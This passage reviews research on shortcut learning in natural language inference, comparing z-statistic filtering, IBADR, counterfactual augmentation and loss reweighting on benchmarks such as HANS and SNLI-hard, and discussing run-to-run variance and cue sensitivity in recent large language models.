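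In the Seq-Z version of SNLI, the highest z for any feature was about 17, down from over 400. For a common feature, a z of 17 is close to an even split across the three labels. For example, if the hypothesis-only model predicts "contradiction" for 300,000 pairs, about 35 percent of them are contradictions. A rare feature with a similar z can still be lopsided. "York Yankees", part of a baseball team's name, had a z of 16.9 for contradiction, which a phrase can reach with only 143 occurrences if all of them are in contradictions.

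### Which steps helped

Wu and colleagues trained BERT-base on several partial versions of the data to control for dataset size, which the 2020 experiment did not do. SNLI-hard contains the test pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. All the generated pairs in this table passed the RoBERTa check.

| Training data | Pairs | SNLI | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 549,000 | 90.45 | 80.34 |
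| SNLI after z-filtering | 127,000 | 84.93 | 80.52 |
| SNLI plus unguided pairs, no z-filter | 1,142,000 | 90.67 | 80.85 |
| SNLI plus guided pairs, no z-filter | 1,142,000 | 90.72 | 81.45 |
| Z-Aug | 1,142,000 | 90.67 | 81.78 |
| Seq-Z, unguided generator | 549,000 | 88.15 | 82.20 |
| Seq-Z, guided generator | 549,000 | 87.59 | 82.35 |
| Seq-Z, full size | 928,000 | 88.08 | 82.82 |

Extra data alone did little to raise the hard score. Doubling SNLI with unguided pairs added only half a point, and using all 3.2 million of them did no better. Seq-Z gained two points with no more pairs than SNLI has. The spread between runs was about half a point, so a two-point gain in an average of five runs is unlikely to be chance.

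Guiding the generator made almost no difference to Seq-Z when the datasets were the same size, so its main benefit is that the filter discards fewer generated pairs. Most of the gain came from the z-filter, and the gain was larger when the filter also removed original pairs. None of the four simple rewrites removed original pairs.

### Comparison with the simple rewrites

These are the suite scores for BERT-base and MultiNLI, averaged over five runs:

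| Test | MultiNLI alone | Z-Aug | Seq-Z | Change with Seq-Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-CD (hypothesis-only cues) | 70.3 | 73.1 | 71.7 | +1.4 |
| PI-SP (hypothesis-only cues) | 73.7 | 76.1 | 77.8 | +4.1 |
| HANS (word overlap) | 53.5 | 61.8 | 66.9 | +13.4 |
| IS-CS (single words) | 64.8 | 69.1 | 71.1 | +6.3 |
| LI-LI (word meaning) | 85.5 | 86.9 | 89.1 | +3.6 |
| LI-TS (swapped sentences) | 81.6 | 83.1 | 82.3 | +0.7 |
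| ST (stress tests) | 69.2 | 70.1 | 69.3 | +0.1 |
| Suite average | 71.2 | 74.3 | 75.4 | +4.2 |

No test score fell, whereas each of the simple rewrites lowered at least one. The text swap, the best of them on average, raised the average score from 72.4 to 73.6. Comparing 75.4 directly with 73.6 would be misleading because the two groups have different baselines. On the stress tests, for example, Seq-Z scores 69.3 and the text swap 66.5, but the text swap gained 3.0 points over its baseline and Seq-Z only 0.1.

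Comparing gains is fairer but still imperfect, because a low baseline leaves more room to improve. If the baseline of Wu and colleagues had scored 63.8 on HANS, as the 2020 baseline did, and Seq-Z had still scored 66.9, the average gain would have been 2.8 points rather than 4.2. The 2020 scores are also medians of three runs, whereas those of Wu and colleagues are averages of five.

Even so, Seq-Z's advantage does not depend on HANS, where it had the most room to improve. On the five tests other than HANS and LI-TS, Seq-Z gained an average of 3.1 points, compared with 0.8 for the text swap. This comparison leaves out LI-TS because the text swap trained on pairs like those in that test.

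The text swap still scores higher on LI-TS, with 86.8 against 82.3. The z-filter's features don't capture the effect of swapping the two sentences, so the filter doesn't select for pairs that would teach a model this effect.

Generating pairs also has no clear advantage over rewriting them when both methods use z-statistics to choose the pairs. PDD, which rewrites pairs with a masked language model, scored 79.12 percent on the matched development pairs of MNLI-hard. Z-Aug, which generates new pairs, scored 78.95 percent, and the two baselines were almost identical. How a method chooses its pairs may therefore matter more than whether it rewrites or generates them.

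### Costs

Training the generator took about 24 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics card, and generating the pairs took another 35 hours per dataset. PDD took about 30 hours. The original recipes for synonyms and masked words don't need a trained generator.

Seq-Z also lowered BERT-base's accuracy on SNLI from 90.45 to 88.08 percent. The hard pairs make up about a third of the test set, and accuracy on them rose, so accuracy on the easy pairs must have fallen by almost five points. Some of this loss is harmless, because a model that stops using a shortcut loses the correct answers it got that way. But a model that fully understood the sentences would get the easy pairs right too, so part of the loss matters. Z-Aug avoided the loss by keeping the original pairs, but this made its gain on the hard pairs smaller.

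Stronger models gained less. With Z-Aug, the suite average rose by 3.1 points for BERT-base, 2.3 for RoBERTa-base and 0.9 for RoBERTa-large.

### IBADR: generating without a list of shortcuts

Wu and colleagues had to choose the features beforehand, so their filter can miss a shortcut that nobody has thought of. *IBADR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaced these hand-picked features with a weak model. They trained GPT-2 large on 2,000 random examples, expecting a model with so little data to learn mostly shortcuts. If this model gives the correct label a high probability, IBADR treats the pair as biased. A contradiction containing "nobody" would probably get a high bias score and an entailment containing it a low one.

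Each round of the method has four steps:

1. The program sorts all the pairs by bias score, divides them into five equal groups and attaches a marker for the group to each pair.
2. A second GPT-2 large model learns to write a pair when given a marker and a label.
3. The program gives this generator a random label and the marker for one of the two least biased groups. It does this 200,000 times.
4. A confidence check discards doubtful pairs, and the rest join the training set.

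There are five rounds. At first, the program always used the marker for the least biased group, but the new pairs became repetitive. Many had a premise that just negated the hypothesis with "not", which introduced another pattern. Choosing between two markers and retraining the weak model on the growing dataset in every round made the pairs more varied.

The bias score is also high for pairs that the weak model classifies easily for legitimate reasons. It is low when the label is wrong, because a model that predicts the correct label gives the wrong one a low probability. The least biased group may therefore contain more than its share of label errors, which the generator would learn to reproduce. The confidence check should remove some of these, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels may remain.

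On HANS, IBADR raised BERT-base from 61.22 to 71.67 percent, averaged over three runs. The group also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | HANS |
|---|---|
| MultiNLI alone | 61.22 |
| IBADR | 71.67 |
| Only the marker for the least biased group | 69.45 |
| Weak model never retrained | 68.90 |
| Generator trained in the first round only | 66.97 |
| No bias markers | 63.07 |

Without the markers, the generated pairs added less than two points. This agrees with what Wu and colleagues found for unguided pairs on SNLI-hard. A small number of well-chosen pairs produced much of the gain. The first 10,000 raised the HANS score to 67.11, and it took 600,000 to reach 71.67.

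IBADR has a higher average on the robustness suite than Seq-Z:

| Test | Seq-Z | IBADR |
|---|---|---|
| PI-CD | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| PI-SP | 77.8 | 76.3 |
| HANS | 66.9 | 71.7 |
| IS-CS | 71.1 | 68.8 |
| LI-LI | 89.1 | 91.4 |
| LI-TS | 82.3 | 82.5 |
| ST | 69.3 | 71.9 |
| Suite average | 75.4 | 76.4 |

For this comparison, Wang and colleagues used the same baseline scores as Wu and colleagues, including 53.5 on HANS and an average of 71.2, which implies a gain of 5.2 points. But elsewhere in the paper, they report their own HANS baseline as 61.22. Using that figure raises the baseline average to 72.3 and reduces the gain to 4.1, about the same as for Seq-Z. The one-point lead in the table is therefore weak evidence that IBADR is better.

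It has a clearer advantage on ordinary test data. Its accuracy on SNLI's development set was 90.32 percent, only 0.29 points below the baseline, and its accuracy on MultiNLI's matched set improved by 1.3 points. Using a newer generator, LLaMA-7b, raised the HANS score by another point. As with z-filtering, stronger models benefited less, and the suite average for RoBERTa-large rose by only 0.7 points.

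### Pairs written by large language models

Large language models write more fluently than GPT-2 and need no training on NLI data, but their pairs can have stronger cues than those written by people. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three models a third of SNLI's premises and the same instructions that SNLI's workers received. They then trained a BERT classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 86 percent of Mistral 7b's hypotheses, 91 percent of Llama-2 70b's and 96 percent of GPT-4's, compared with 72 percent of SNLI's own.

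The cues resemble those in SNLI. Entailed hypotheses tend to contain generic words such as "person" and "outdoors", and neutral ones add intentions or relationships, such as "practicing" or "friends". Contradictions often describe an activity that rules out the one in the premise. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of the total.

The word "swimming" occurred 16,281 times in GPT-4's hypotheses, 92 percent of them in contradictions, giving it a z-score of about 159. In the matching third of SNLI, "sleeping" has a z-score of about 45. The fuller 2025 version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found that a simple classifier could label more than 60 percent of any model's hypotheses correctly using only ten words. With ten words from SNLI, the classifier was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common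 label.

Some of the cues came from the prompt. The words "someone" and "catch" both appear in the instructions' example of a neutral hypothesis, and both became signs of a neutral label in Llama's output. Varying the examples between requests might reduce this, but Proebsting and Poliak did not test it.

Such cues can remain even when labels are accurate, so a check for label noise can miss them. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3 percent of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300, slightly more than the 92.7 percent for SNLI, yet GPT-4's labels were the easiest to predict from the hypotheses alone. They studied only raw output, however, and a filter like that of Wu and colleagues could remove many of the repeated phrases.

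Later work also found repetition. *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025) used synthetic NLI examples of particular grammatical constructions. A linguist judged 94 of 100 labels correct but noticed that some hypotheses differed by only one word.

Generating pairs on varied subjects may help. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) reports that Hosseini and colleagues had a language model write pairs across many domains, and that training on them significantly improved performance on unfamiliar domains. Improving performance on new domains is a different goal from removing shortcuts, since a model can use the same shortcut in every domain.

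The difficulty of the generated pairs also matters. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) reports that fine-tuning large language models on NLI data improved their accuracy on similar pairs but greatly reduced it on unfamiliar datasets. Replacing some of the training pairs with generated ones helped mainly on the easier unfamiliar datasets, because the generated pairs were often too simple. Prompting for more complex pairs helped on both the easier and the harder datasets. The study also found that recent language models are much more robust to unfamiliar data than models like BERT, so z-filtering and IBADR may not improve recent models as much.

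A low hypothesis-only score does not always prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models scored between 21 and 29 percent without the premise, and describes this as below the random baseline of 33.3 percent. But these are F1 scores, and if they are averaged over the three labels, a model that always gives the same answer would score about 17 percent despite being right a third of the time. Unlike the BERT classifier in the 2024 study, the Gemma models also seem not to have been trained on the dataset's hypotheses, so they had no chance to learn its particular cues.

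### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is a copy of a training pair, edited so that its label changes. If only the premise is edited, the same hypothesis appears with two different labels, so its words alone no longer determine the label. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes applied this to SNLI pairs containing two-word phrases strongly associated with a label, such as "nobody is". The language model gpt-5-mini edited each premise as little as possible. For example, adding "inside" to a premise about two boys on a trampoline turns the hypothesis "The boys are outside" from an entailment into a contradiction. Two language models, including gpt-5-mini, had to approve every edit.

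The test set consists of 468 SNLI development pairs and their edited copies. A model scores a point for consistency only if it labels both the original and the copy correctly, so a hypothesis-only model scores zero. Further training on 14,631 original pairs and their copies raised ELECTRA-small's consistency from 63.5 to 81.0 percent, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs from 89.4 to 84.1 percent. Mixing in an equal number of random SNLI pairs, newly selected for each pass through the data, kept that accuracy at 88.4 percent without reducing consistency.

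Román Jaimes attributes the fall to forgetting, but the labels may also contribute. The edits turn entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral pairs into one or the other. No edited pair is neutral, so neutral pairs make up only a sixth of the new data, and a model trained on it may predict neutral too rarely. It could also learn that a pair is never neutral when its premise reads like gpt-5-mini's writing. The test set has the same imbalance and comes from the same process, so some of the gain in consistency may reflect these patterns. Román Jaimes reports no result on HANS or another outside test that could settle this.

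The edits also leave part of the cue in place. In the test set, "nobody is" used to mark a contradiction every time and now does so half the time, still more than the third expected from an even split across three labels. A hypothesis-only model still labelled 49.3 percent of the test pairs correctly, compared with 41.7 percent for always choosing the most common label.

Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) did use an outside test in *SALAD*, and most forms of augmentation failed it. They trained RoBERTa-large on 1,666 original NLI pairs plus different kinds of added data, then tested it on counterfactual pairs written by people and on MNLI-hard. The augmentation methods included EDA, which makes random edits, AugGPT, which has GPT-3 rephrase the text, and *DISCO* (2022), which uses GPT-3 to write counterfactuals.

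| Method | Counterfactual test | MNLI-hard, matched | MNLI-hard, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 69.90 | 73.27 | 73.97 |
| EDA | 67.58 | 70.93 | 71.12 |
| AugGPT | 69.61 | 73.62 | 74.38 |
| Human counterfactuals | 71.60 | 71.74 | 71.47 |
| DISCO | 78.66 | 68.42 | 67.60 |
| SALAD | 80.91 | 74.06 | 74.93 |

Bae and colleagues found that training on counterfactuals from people or from DISCO improved accuracy on other counterfactuals but lowered it on MNLI-hard, where the hypothesis-only cues point to the wrong label. They started from far fewer original pairs than SNLI provides, so the added pairs may have had too much influence. In DISCO's own evaluation, however, adding its pairs to a subset of SNLI raised the average score on several robustness tests from 71.0 to 77.5.

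SALAD was the only counterfactual method that improved on both tests, and its training procedure seems to be the reason. For each original text, the program makes one copy that hides some unimportant words and has GPT-4o-mini write another with the opposite label. Training adds the penalty

max(0, d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + α)

where x is the original, x⁺ is the copy with hidden words, x⁻ is the counterfactual and d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts. The penalty is zero once the counterfactual is farther from the original than the other copy is, by at least the margin α. When Bae and colleagues used their counterfactuals as ordinary training data, without this penalty, the average on the two MNLI-hard sets was 68.78 percent. That is almost five points below the model trained only on the originals. The full method reached 74.49, a gain of less than one point.

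Work on languages other than English suggests that the quality of the counterfactuals matters too. *Macro* (2026) tested different sources of counterfactuals for topic classification. Only one improved accuracy on both datasets, and another lowered it on both. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), which covers NLI and topic classification, found that counterfactuals in several languages helped more than English ones alone, particularly for languages with less training data, such as Swahili.

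## Why weakening one shortcut leaves the others in place

A new training pair is evidence against a shortcut only if it contains the cue and has a label other than the one the shortcut predicts. Most simple rewrites produce few such pairs, and a rewrite that produces many for one cue may produce none for another. Counting labels is enough to show this, but the counts do not predict how much a model will learn.

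### Counting one cue

Suppose the word in the earlier example occurs in 100 hypotheses, 60 of them in contradictions and the other 40 split evenly between entailment and neutral pairs. The table shows how different changes to the training set would affect the word as a cue. All the figures are calculated for this invented word.

| Change to the training set | Hypotheses with the word | Share that are contradictions | z for contradiction |
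|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60% | 5.7 |
| Add 100 copies that replace the word | 100 | 60% | 5.7 |
| Add 100 copies that keep the word | 200 | 60% | 8.0 |
| Add 120 occurrences spread evenly over the labels | 220 | 45% | 3.8 |
| Add 40 entailments and 40 neutral pairs with the word | 180 | 33% | 0 |
| Remove 40 of the contradictions | 60 | 33% | 0 |

Synonym replacement has its best chance of weakening a cue when the copies replace the cue word itself. Even then, the original pairs stay in the training set, so the word predicts contradiction as well as before. If the program always picks the same substitute, 60 percent of the substitute's new occurrences are also contradictions, and the dataset has two cues. A pretrained model that treats the two words alike is in effect trained on 200 examples of a single cue.

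Back-translation usually keeps negation words, and masking keeps the word when it hits other words instead. As in the earlier example of "sleeping", z rises only because there are more examples. The rise to 8.0 exaggerates the change because the formula assumes independent examples and copies are not independent, but the copies still give a model no reason to use the word less. Dataset size has a similar effect in real data. *Competency Problems* shows mathematically that larger datasets are more likely to contain significant cues, and a subset with 24 percent of the data had far fewer of them.

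The 120 evenly labeled occurrences represent an idealised text swap, in which the word also occurs in 120 premises and a third of those pairs are contradictions. The swap weakens the cue but does not remove it.

Only the last two changes remove the cue, and both require a program to choose pairs by their labels. PDD and z-filtering choose pairs this way, but the four simple rewrites treat all labels the same.

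Balancing one cue perfectly does not balance the other words in the new pairs. Suppose a second word occurs in 100 hypotheses, half of them entailments, for a z of 3.5. If all 40 added entailments happen to contain it, 90 of its 140 occurrences are entailments and its z more than doubles, to 7.8.

That is an extreme case, but text generators do reuse wording. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, the capitalized word "There" predicted the entailment label in hypotheses written by language models, but not in SNLI's. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on one model's output also did much better on other models' output than on SNLI, which suggests that language models share cues that differ from those in human writing. Adding model-written pairs to SNLI could dilute the old cues and introduce new ones.

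### Counting word overlap

The same counting applies to word overlap. Synonyms and paraphrases mostly add entailments with low overlap, while HANS calls for non-entailments with high overlap.

McCoy and colleagues counted 2,419 MultiNLI pairs with complete overlap, of which 89 percent are entailments. A synonym copy that contains a word missing from the premise no longer has complete overlap, so it isn't counted and the share stays at 89 percent. Reducing the share of entailments to one third would take about 4,055 more non-entailments with complete overlap, equal to roughly 1 percent of the training set.

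Min and colleagues changed BERT's behaviour with a tenth of that number. Even if all 405 of their reversed sentences count as complete overlap, adding them lowers the entailment share only to 76 percent and z only from about 58 to 49. Label counts can therefore show that a rewrite adds no counterexamples, but they can't show how far a model will generalize from the counterexamples it is trained on.

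Balancing labels may also help less than adding the same number of ordinary pairs. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested counterfactual pairs, which people had edited to change the label. Adding them to a small starting set improved accuracy on other datasets, but no more than adding a similar amount of unedited data did. On some challenge examples, the edited pairs made models less robust. The improvement in accuracy went along with a greater variety of word sequences, and variety alone might also explain some of the gains from the four simple rewrites.

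### Trade-offs without any new data

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove shortcuts by changing how BERT-base learned from the original MultiNLI pairs, and again scores rose on some tests and fell on others. They first trained three models, each limited to one shortcut. Two were the hypothesis-only and sentence-length classifiers they had already tested on MultiNLI. The third, the overlap model, used features such as the share of the hypothesis's words that appear in the premise and whether the whole hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise.

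They then used each shortcut model in two ways. One was the product-of-experts method, which multiplies its probabilities by those of the main model during training. The other was reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each training pair by

α = 1 − b

where b is the probability that the shortcut model gives to the correct label. A pair that the shortcut model gets right with 90 percent confidence has a weight of 0.1. A pair whose correct label gets only 20 percent has a weight of 0.8, so BERT learns mostly from pairs on which the shortcut fails.

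| Test | No correction | Overlap, reweighted | Overlap, product | Hypothesis-only, reweighted | Hypothesis-only, product | Length, reweighted | Length, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-CD (hypothesis-only cues) | 72.2 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 72.6 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| PI-SP (hypothesis-only cues) | 73.9 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 74.7 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 73.3 |
| HANS (word overlap) | 63.8 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 56.9 | 59.5 |
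| IS-CS (single words) | 65.4 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 67.1 | 68.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| LI-LI (word meaning) | 85.6 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Average of four general tests | 58.0 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 83.5 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 80.3 | 80.9 |

Correcting for overlap with the product method raised the HANS score by 7.2 points and lowered the PI-SP score by 3.8. It also raised the LI-LI score by 2.2, probably because many of LI-LI's pairs are contradictions with high overlap. The loss on PI-SP may mean that BERT relied more on cues in the hypothesis once overlap became less useful in training. Jha and colleagues' small network similarly switched from one weak feature to another.

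The evidence for such a switch is weak, though, because the 3.8-point loss on PI-SP amounts to only 14 pairs. Reweighting for overlap produced a similar loss, and both methods also lowered scores on PI-CD, so the direction is at least consistent.

The overlap correction raised the score on the test for its own shortcut. The product version of the hypothesis-only correction instead lowered PI-CD by 0.4 points and PI-SP by 0.9, although Liu and colleagues say that every correction raised the score on its own test. Correcting for sentence length gave the highest score on PI-SP but lowered the HANS score by 6.9 points, far more than any of the four rewrites did. Liu and colleagues do not explain this drop.

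### Correcting for three shortcuts at once

If each correction fixes one shortcut, the obvious next step is to apply all three. Liu and colleagues tried three ways of doing so:

| Test | No correction | Multiply the three weights | Multiply the models' probabilities | Combine three corrected models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-CD | 72.2 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 72.6 |
| PI-SP | 73.9 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 73.9 |
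| HANS | 63.8 | 54.6 | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| IS-CS | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| LI-LI | 85.6 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| Average of four general tests | 58.0 | 57.1 | 55.9 | 58.1 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 83.5 | 84.0 | 81.2 | 84.5 |

Multiplying the weights lowered the HANS score to 54.6, worse than any single correction and 9.2 points below uncorrected BERT. This may be because a pair that helps against one shortcut loses weight when another shortcut model predicts its label correctly. Suppose a non-entailment pair has high overlap, so the overlap model gives the correct label a probability of only 10 percent. With the overlap correction alone, the pair's weight is 0.9. If the hypothesis-only model gives the correct label 90 percent and the length model gives it 40 percent, the combined weight is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.054. Only pairs that all three models get wrong keep a high weight, and mislabeled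 pairs are probably overrepresented among them.

Training three models separately, each with its own reweighting, and combining their predictions worked best. The combined models scored 72.5 on HANS, higher than any of the three alone, while their PI-SP score stayed at 73.9. But combining models usually improves scores, so some of the gain may not come from the reweighting, and Liu and colleagues don't report a combination of three uncorrected BERT-base models for comparison. None of the three models resists all the shortcuts on its own.

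Trade-offs also appear between tasks. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava compared several corrections on NLI and on detecting toxic comments. A product-of-experts method with additional weighting raised BERT-base's HANS score from 52.4 to 65.0 percent, the best result among the corrections. On toxic comments, the same method reached only 64.7 percent accuracy for the worst-served group. Retraining only the model's last layer on balanced groups achieved the best accuracy for that group, 71.8 percent, but did not help on NLI.

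### Differences between training runs

To measure how much results vary by chance, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT-base on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training pairs and the random starting weights of the final classification layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on MultiNLI's matched development set, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1 percent of the labels on average.

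On HANS, the same models differed enormously. The table shows accuracy on overlap examples whose correct answer is non-entailment.

| Type of example | Lowest | Average | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All overlap non-entailments | 5% | 28% | 55% | 12 |
| Subject and object reversed | 0% | 19% | 66% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% | 14 |
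| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% | 15 |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% | 1 |

If BERT is trained only once before and once after a rewrite, its scores could differ by 50 points for reasons unrelated to the rewrite. The gain from Min and colleagues' reversed sentences is too large to explain this way. With 405 added pairs, BERT averaged 71 percent on the overlap non-entailments, higher than the best of the 100 ordinary runs.

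Overall HANS scores vary less, because five of the six categories were fairly stable. The published standard deviations imply a spread of about 2 to 3 points. If the spread is 2.5 points, the median of three runs has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the difference between two such medians has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The 7.2-point gain from correcting for overlap is three times this last figure. The 2.7-point gain from paraphrasing is barely larger than one standard error, and the other three rewrites changed HANS scores by less than one standard error.

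The same calculation applies to the suite average. Wu and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs, so the difference between two medians of three runs has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The text swap's gain of 1.2 points, the largest of the four, is less than two standard errors.

Different groups report different HANS baselines, probably because their training set-ups differ in ways that affect the score, rather than by chance. The 100 runs averaged 57 percent, and even a run that matched the best of them in each of the six HANS categories would reach only about 65 percent overall. Liu and colleagues report a baseline of 63.8 percent, the median of three runs. A gain measured in one set-up may therefore not carry over to another.

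Methods that reduce shortcuts can also make scores vary more between runs. The standard deviation of the HANS score rose from 2.3 points to 6.1 with Z-Aug and to 3.7 with Seq-Z, so such methods need more runs than the baseline to give a reliable average.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that training can end in many solutions that fit MultiNLI equally well, so small random differences decide which one a model reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes supporting follow-up work on the same 100 models. The models that did relatively well on the overlap examples and those that failed lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training error with higher error between them. Since both kinds do well on MultiNLI, adding more pairs like those in MultiNLI would not favour either. McCoy and colleagues propose training sets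 that cover more linguistic phenomena, or models with stronger built-in preferences.

Larger models can vary even more between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) trained BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a small paraphrase-detection dataset. The test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. Most of the variation in BERT-base came from the limited number of test examples, and its estimated standard deviation on unlimited test data was only 0.21 points. For BERT-large the estimate was 2.08, so some of those models really were better than others. MultiNLI is much larger than MRPC, which may make training on it more stable, but three runs are few for either model.

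The label checks covered 50 pairs per rewrite, which leaves an uncertainty of about 10 points either way for most methods. Among the synonym copies, the true share of correct labels could be from roughly 71 to 93 percent. Narrowing this range to 2 points either way would take about 1,400 pairs. The checks are therefore too imprecise to show whether label noise or the lack of counterexamples limited the rewrites more.

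### Better pretraining helped more than rewriting

All the models in the next table were trained on MultiNLI, and only one had rewritten pairs in its training data. ESIM, the recurrent model, predates BERT.

| Model | HANS | Suite average | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 49.8 | 60.1 | 77.3 |
| BERT-base | 63.8 | 72.4 | 83.5 |
| BERT-base with swapped copies | 63.5 | 73.6 | 83.7 |
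| BERT-large | 70.4 | 75.7 | 85.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 72.0 | 77.8 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.0 | 81.5 | 89.9 |

Switching from BERT-base to RoBERTa-large raised the suite average by 9.1 points, more than seven times the gain from the best rewrite. Model size explains only part of this increase. RoBERTa-base is about as large as BERT-base but had more extensive pretraining, and it improved on BERT-base by more than BERT-large did.

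Wu and colleagues also found that RoBERTa without debiased data outperformed BERT-base with it. RoBERTa-base averaged 77.6 on the suite and RoBERTa-large 80.9, while BERT-base reached only 75.4 with the best generated dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava reported a similar result on HANS, where uncorrected RoBERTa-base scored 74.5 and BERT-base with its best correction scored 65.0.

RoBERTa-large also beat BERT-base on all seven parts of the suite, without the kind of trade-off that the corrections produced. But a more accurate model should do better on almost any test, so each gain needs to be compared with the 6.4 points that RoBERTa-large gained on MultiNLI itself. It gained 16.2 points on HANS, which suggests that it relied much less on word overlap. It gained 7.8 and 5.3 points on the hypothesis-only tests, about as much as expected from its higher general accuracy. PI-SP consists of pairs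 from MultiNLI's mismatched set, and RoBERTa-large was about 10 points worse on them than on the whole set, as BERT-base had been. Better pretraining seems to have weakened the word-overlap shortcut but left the hypothesis-only shortcut roughly as it was.

RoBERTa's improvement over BERT was also uneven across the surface patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava tested. The three patterns that BERT relied on and RoBERTa did not were all associated with contradiction. On toxic comments, RoBERTa's accuracy for the worst-served group was 3.3 points lower than BERT's, so its pretraining did not stop it from associating demographic groups with toxicity.

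More training data can also help if it is the right kind. When Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on MultiNLI and SNLI together, it averaged 79.4 on the suite. Adding about 250,000 pairs that a program recast from other language tasks left the average at 79.3. Then adding about 163,000 pairs that people wrote to fool models raised it to 80.7. The smaller addition helped more, presumably because the people writing it were looking for pairs on which a model's shortcuts fail.

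### Shortcuts in current models

Large language models still show signs of the old shortcuts, though each often has a modest effect. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5.1 on sets of sentence pairs that shared a cue and contained equal numbers of each label. A model that ignored the cue and made no other systematic errors would choose each label a third of the time.

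| Cue shared by all the pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap above 80% | 43.1% | 21.4% | 35.4% |
| Word overlap below 20% | 31.6% | 37.2% | 31.2% |
| Hypothesis shorter by more than five words | 39.4% | 25.2% | 35.4% |
| A word such as "might" in either sentence | 39.5% | 25.8% | 34.7% |
| Mostly male occupation, then a man | 58.9% | 6.3% | 34.8% |
| Mostly female occupation, then a man | 36.0% | 6.3% | 57.7% |

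In the last two sets, the premise gives a person's occupation but not their gender, and the hypothesis refers to a man. GPT-5.1 tended to treat a plumber as male and a nanny as not male.

With 3,000 pairs, the standard error is under one point, so the excess of "entailment" answers at high overlap is not sampling error. It might still come from wrong labels in MultiNLI, because drawing equal numbers of each label can magnify a small error rate. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 pairs with high overlap include 800 true entailments and 100 true neutral pairs. If 5 percent of the entailments are mislabeled as neutral, 40 of the 140 pairs labeled neutral are really entailments. A perfect model would then answer "entailment" for about 43 percent of a balanced sample, as GPT-5.1 did.

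HANS avoids this problem because its labels follow from templates. With only an instruction in the prompt, Qwen3-235B scored 76.2 percent on it, Gemma 3 27B 73.7 and Llama 3.1 8B 65.5. Adding three worked examples raised the scores to 79.8, 76.5 and 69.9. RoBERTa-large, a far smaller model trained on MultiNLI, had scored 80.0 in 2020. The paper gives no separate scores for entailments and non-entailments, so some of the mistakes may be unrelated to overlap.

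Sun and colleagues then built a benchmark of 6,000 template pairs in which five cues all point to entailment: high overlap, high similarity in meaning, a shorter hypothesis, a speculative word, and "he" for someone in a mostly male occupation. A third of the pairs really are entailments. In a second set, each pair has three of the five cues.

| Model | Three cues | Three cues, with reasoning | Five cues | Five cues, with reasoning |
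|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6 | 71.4 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5 | 81.7 | 54.7 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7 | 87.9 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

With five cues, all four models did much worse, and reasoning before answering helped by at most 2.3 points. Most of the errors were on neutral pairs and contradictions, as one would expect if the cues pushed the models towards entailment. Sun and colleagues conclude that models can resist a single simple cue but fail when several appear together.

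However, the male-occupation cue, which appears in every pair in the five-cue set, may explain much of the drop. With that cue alone, GPT-5.1 answered "neutral" only 6.3 percent of the time, so it missed at least four in five of the neutral pairs and could not have scored above 73 percent.

The neutral labels in that set are also debatable. They assume that a hypothesis about what "he" might do does not follow from a premise that never gives the person's gender. Many readers would take "he" to mean the person just mentioned and would call the pair an entailment. But these labels cannot fully explain the models' errors, because a model that got every neutral pair wrong and all the others right would score 67 percent, and all four models scored lower.

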